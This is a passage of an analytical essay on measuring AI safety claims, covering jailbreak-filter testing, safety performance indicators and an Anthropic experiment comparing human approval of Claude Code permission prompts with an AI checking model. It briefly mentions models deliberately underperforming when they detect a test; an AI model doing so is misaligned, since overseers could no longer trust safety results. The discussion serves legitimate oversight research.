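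These observations were informal and included no agreement statistic, and the participants matched problems to requirements instead of features to principles. But the difficulty probably carries over, because both tasks involve deciding what a broad word like "privacy" covers. Prégent and Grinbaum consider such disagreement normal and useful for teaching, but it is a problem for a company that presents a single set of matches as fact.

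Raters also need to know whether a feature is in force. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), assessors gave security controls the same rating 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58 when near misses received partial credit. Their disagreements clustered around controls that were documented but had no separate artefact to inspect. The filter's raters should therefore see its settings and logs as well as its description.

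Kappa can mislead when nearly every answer is the same. In *AgentStripes* (2026), judges rated the documented features of AI agents. On one item, 75 of 76 ratings fell in the same category, yet a related measure of chance-corrected agreement was 0.00. The company should also publish the raw ratings so that readers can tell this situation from real disagreement.

Raters may agree that a feature satisfies a principle only because they are all equally generous. The company can test for this by including a deliberately poor design, such as a filter that blocks only messages containing the word "bioweapon", described in the same style as the real one. If 18 of 20 raters say that the real filter adequately reduces misuse and 16 say the same of the poor one, their approval has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. If only 4 approve the poor one, the ratio is 4.5.

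### 6. Watch a figure while people use the product

A test before release can't show how well the filter will block next year's jailbreaks. Makers of self-driving vehicles have a similar problem, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires them to use safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false and someone has to find out why.

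A performance figure is a safety indicator only if some safety claim depends on it. A smooth ride pleases passengers, but that alone doesn't make it a safety indicator. Similarly, "the filter blocked two million requests last month" has no threshold and supports no particular claim. The number could rise because the filter improved, attacks increased, or the filter started blocking students.

A company can't monitor its filter's miss rate from the filter's own records, because they don't show which dangerous requests it missed. Reading random conversations wouldn't help much either. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous and the filter misses 1% of those, reviewers would have to read about ten million conversations to find one miss. The company could instead send 299 new test requests through the live product each month and treat seven or more misses as a breach. If the true miss rate rose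 to 3%, this test would detect the change in the first month about four times out of five.

A single bad event doesn't always breach a threshold. Koopman and Kane give the example of a vehicle fleet with a budget of one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. One such incident might be within the budget or the start of a trend, and only data from the whole fleet can show which.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes lagging indicators, which measure harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which give early warning. UL 4600 doesn't accept lagging indicators alone. For the filter, the number of confirmed misuse cases would be a lagging indicator, and the hours a red team needs to find a new jailbreak would be a leading one.

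A claim can be false even when its indicator shows no problem. Ratiu and colleagues suggest watching for serious incidents that none of the lower-level indicators predicted. If investigators found that someone had used the chatbot to work on a pathogen during a month when the tests found no problems, the company would need to replace its tests as well as fix its filter.

Srivastava proposes recording which parts of the system each piece of evidence depends on, so that the evidence can be kept up to date as the product changes. By default, a major change to a critical part invalidates the evidence, while a minor one requires a new test. If the company replaced the model behind its filter, the 299 clean tests would no longer support the claim, but a check of how the company handles account bans might still be valid.

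### 7. Name the person who withdraws the claim

The company should name the person who must withdraw the claim when a threshold is breached, because otherwise everyone can wait for someone else to act. It should also set a deadline and say what happens to the product in the meantime. Srivastava adds that each authorisation should have an expiry date, and that for serious risks the person who approves a system shouldn't be its business owner or the person who evaluated it.

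A developer can withdraw the claim without withdrawing the product. Ratiu and colleagues describe responses for self-driving vehicles that range from correcting the safety case to reducing the vehicles' speed or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. For the chatbot, the equivalents might be repairing the filter, closing new accounts, or turning off answers about biology.

Clymer and colleagues give their invented developer one month to reduce the risk. To check whether that is fast enough, they simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because attackers need time to carry out their plans, so one month is enough. They say it would be too slow if an attacker could cause large-scale harm within days.

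The withdrawal should be public. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* treats it as a failure if readers can't tell what happened to a claim after someone challenged or withdrew it. A company that deletes the filter's row without announcing it leaves customers relying on the old version of the table.

### Objections to measuring principles

Principles such as dignity and autonomy have no obvious unit of measurement, but a company may still be able to measure part of a principle and say which part. For example, it could ask users whether they felt pressured and set a limit on how many say yes. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) reviews the measures that computing researchers have proposed for eleven ethical principles, some mathematical and others based on people's behaviour or their own reports.

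But this doesn't settle what the principle means. A user can feel free while a system manipulates them. The disagreements in Prégent and Grinbaum's sessions were about which value was at stake, and no survey of users would resolve that. Where people can't agree on any result that would count against a match, the company should offer the match only as an illustration.

Once a company has promised a miss rate below 1%, its engineers also have a reason to make the filter better at passing the test instead of better at stopping attackers. A company can similarly lower its workplace injury rate by changing what it records as an injury. The best defence is to keep test requests secret and replace them often. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that doesn't train its safeguards on the red team's requests, except when it patches a jailbreak the team has found.

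That exception is hard to avoid, since nobody would leave a known flaw unfixed just to preserve a test. Secrecy also makes the result harder to check. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) discusses a typical claim, that a model refuses 99% of jailbreak attempts, and finds that developers usually withhold the attempts and don't supply the grading rules. An independent body could hold the test set and publish the grading rules, though everyone else would then have to trust it.

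Even a test run honestly may measure the wrong thing. Kaur compared the prompts in two well-known safety test sets with about 9,000 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. That doesn't show how well the test prompts represent attackers, who also differ from ordinary users. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* nominally measured a fault's size by how much of a component's definition it changed, but a measure using traffic predicted the results better. The researchers learned this because they had planned to compare the two. A company that tracks only one measure might never learn that another predicts results better.

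A third objection, from the philosophy of science, is that every test of a claim also relies on other assumptions, so a company can always blame a failed test on one of them. Listing and checking the assumptions beforehand removes the most convenient excuses, but nobody can think of them all. If the company discovers a new problem with the test afterwards, the fairest rule is to allow another test and treat the claim as unresolved until the result is in.

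The assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use is especially hard to check. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues based part of their argument on models' apparent inability to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test. If a model does this, a clean result may show less than even a positive control suggests. A company can't check this assumption just once, because each new model may be better at recognising tests.

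All this takes far more work than writing a table, so the effort should match the possible harm. A mapping for a to-do list might need only a quick user study, while the filter should go through all seven steps. UL 4600 takes a similar approach. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Koopman says companies need to act only on the items that matter in the standard's hundreds of pages, and that the aim is to keep them from overlooking something important.

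The reply is weakest for the rarest and worst harms. To support a miss rate below one in a million, the company would need about three million independent tests without a miss, and the calculation still wouldn't cover attackers who adapt. Kaur argues that for rates that low, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger test sets. The company could test whether the model has enough knowledge to be dangerous, or whether suppliers would sell an amateur the necessary materials.

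## What happened when one mapping was measured?

In August 2026, a year after citing Claude Code's permission prompts as an example of human control, Anthropic published an experiment on whether the prompts lead people to catch dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but were not told which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

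The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, with a 95% interval of about 11.5% to 15.7%. Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, and the rest of the table is calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
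|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People would add little as a backup to the check. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If the two had failed independently, testers would have caught about 16 of the check's 116 misses, but they caught only 6. Using both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

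Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that repeated prompts wear people out, but that explains only a small part of the result, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Showing fewer prompts would probably not bring people close to the check's rate. The decline may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts. People who click quickly may get there more often, and Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap.

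Some approval prompts are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. The commands in Anthropic's study were clearly dangerous, so they were easier for its testers to judge.

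### What the usage figures add

Alongside the experiment, Anthropic reported that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve prompts without reading them.

Users may well approve commands without reading them, but the approval rate is poor evidence of this because most commands are safe. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9%, and someone who never reads them approves 100%. Real users approve fewer than either. The rate also doesn't show why people approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests habit, fatigue and the need to keep moving as alternative explanations to growing trust.

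Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests they pay more attention to plans, which counts in favour of Plan Mode. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design or Claude misunderstood the task. They might still approve a plan that contains a dangerous step. To measure whether users catch bad plans, somebody would have to plant dangerous steps in plans, as the vendor did with commands.

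The settings are more informative, because a permission prompt can help only if it appears. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. Suppose users catch 13.6% of dangerous commands in sessions that start with prompts on, and none in the other quarter. If dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions, users catch about 10% overall, before accounting for the broad rules.

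People also rely less on approval prompts as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

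Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. It also gives other possible reasons: experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings pushed newcomers towards approving each action.

More interruptions don't necessarily mean that users catch more dangers. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some corrections may have prevented damage, but none of the five reasons that Anthropic lists is specifically about stopping a dangerous action. An interruption can also come too late, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and a command can delete a folder in much less time.

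### Able to refuse, unlikely to notice

The experiment refutes the claim that approval prompts lead typical users to catch dangerous commands, at least for users like these testers. The invented safety claim discussed earlier, that programmers stop at least 95% of seriously damaging commands, also fails by a wide margin. Even if working programmers were five times as good as the testers, they would catch only 68%.

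The result does not contradict the claim that users can refuse a command or stop the agent, and 143 testers did refuse. But this claim is much weaker than a claim that oversight is effective. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that effective oversight requires people to know enough about the system, see what it does, have meaningful control over it, and intervene in time. Without these conditions, an approval prompt can be "nominal" oversight, which looks like supervision but doesn't give people the means to act. The prompts gave every tester a chance to intervene, but most didn't use it when it mattered.

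The experiment therefore barely contradicts Anthropic's original row. Anthropic had claimed only that Claude Code asks first, which was true whether people approved dangerous commands or refused them.

The average may also hide large differences between people. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the result would be the same whether one person in seven read every prompt carefully or everyone caught about one danger in seven. In the first case, a minority would have real control through the prompts and might lose it by switching to the check. In March, Anthropic conceded that for someone who carefully reviews every action, the check is "arguably a regression". The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

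It would help to know how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If the rate was 3%, the same as ordinary users' overall refusal rate, the testers were about 4.5 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one. The prompts would then have given people some help in telling the two apart, but far too little to rely on.

### How much weight the result can bear

The most serious objection is that the testers were risking nothing of their own. Someone who knows the files belong to a research vendor might approve a command they would never allow on their own computer. This probably lowered the refusal rate. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have raised it, and nobody can tell from the published figures which effect was larger.

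A survey of working developers suggests that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, 79% of whom frequently used Claude Code. Asked about seven types of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same.

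Higher stakes didn't seem to make these developers more careful. The 65 who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than the others did. Of the developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% reported approving at least one type this way, compared with 43% of the rest. This second difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The answers are self-reported, and the sample wasn't meant to be representative. The survey is good evidence that inattention is common in real work, but it can't confirm the 13.6% figure.

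Other conditions can produce a very different rate. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a pass to an airport lounge or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Their job was probably easier because the descriptions were in plain language, the session was short, and unwanted actions were common. The two percentages also don't measure quite the same skill, because a person might reasonably be happy for an assistant to call the airport unasked. Still, Yan's result suggests that 13.6% isn't a fixed fact about people and that other prompts could work better than Claude Code's.

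The August experiment also covers only single commands that are obviously dangerous. It gives no rate for harm spread over several innocent-looking steps, which would probably be harder for people to spot and might be harder for the check too.

The 89% is less certain than you'd expect from a sample of 1,053, because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only 20, and the check always treated the same command the same way, the result would be equivalent to blocking about 18 out of 20, with a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 99%. Even the bottom of that range is far above the testers' rate. The experiment also didn't measure false alarms, though Anthropic had reported in March that the check rarely blocked harmless actions in its own employees' work.

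Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the experiment in the same post that announced the check as the new default and told customers that the check lets Claude work for longer without interruption. A poor score for the prompts helped to justify that product decision, whereas a year earlier it would have embarrassed the company. The vendor recorded the testers' answers, which is some protection, but outsiders can't examine the commands or the individual results. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that people stop paying attention to constant requests for confirmation, but pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks on agents.

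Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so people doing riskier work may have been more likely to keep manual approval.

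Given these doubts, the measured rate could be well off. But for typical users to reliably catch dangerous commands, the result would have to be wrong by a factor of six or seven, which seems unlikely.

### Whose control?

By December 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions in recent versions of Claude Code, in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The experiment suggests this default is safer for people who would otherwise click through the prompts, but whether it keeps humans in control is a separate question.

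Anthropic's experiment measures how well a safeguard prevents harm. A check that blocked every dangerous command and that no user could overrule or switch off would score 100%, but its users would have less control than before. Preventing harm is a good aim, but it belongs under a different principle, such as "prevent actions that would seriously harm the user".

Auto mode could also reasonably be called human control, though it is control by delegation. People who delegate a decision still control it as long as they give the instructions, can see what happens and can end the arrangement. Claude Code's users can add rules for the check, return to manual approval or stop Claude altogether, and the check hands decisions back to them if it keeps blocking actions. To support the claim that users keep control, Anthropic would need evidence that they understand what they have delegated and notice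 when the check gets something wrong.

Asking users whether they feel in control wouldn't be enough. Yan's participants reported high control under all three designs in the study, including one in which they wrote standing rules for the assistant and blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions.

Anthropic's descriptions of oversight have moved along with the product:

| Date | What Anthropic wrote | Who judges the individual action |
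|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Anthropic: Claude Code must ask for approval before changing code or systems | The user |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" | The user, if they choose to step in |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: Plan Mode moves oversight from the individual step to the overall strategy | Nobody has to, once the user approves the plan |
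| December 2026 | Anthropic: a second model reviews actions "instead of you" | Usually the check |

Each statement is defensible, and Anthropic made the last change openly, with figures that reflect badly on its earlier example. Anthropic justified the February wording by arguing that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The August result supports that argument.

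Still, the sequence shows how easily a company could hide a failed mapping. Anthropic's control principle is broad enough to fit both the old default and the new one, so its wording hasn't had to change. A future version of the table could replace "approval prompts" with "auto mode", mention that users can stop Claude at any time, and leave out the sentence about asking first. A new reader would see a full row, with no sign that the previous feature had done badly when measured. To prevent this, the company could keep the old row with its date and the 13.6% result, and add a separate row for auto mode that states whether the claim is about control or about preventing harm.

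The February wording could become a testable claim about control. The obvious test cases are the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed. Testers refused six of these when prompted. In auto mode no prompt would appear, so an experimenter could simulate the commands, show their progress on screen, and count how many users stop Claude before the damage would have been done.
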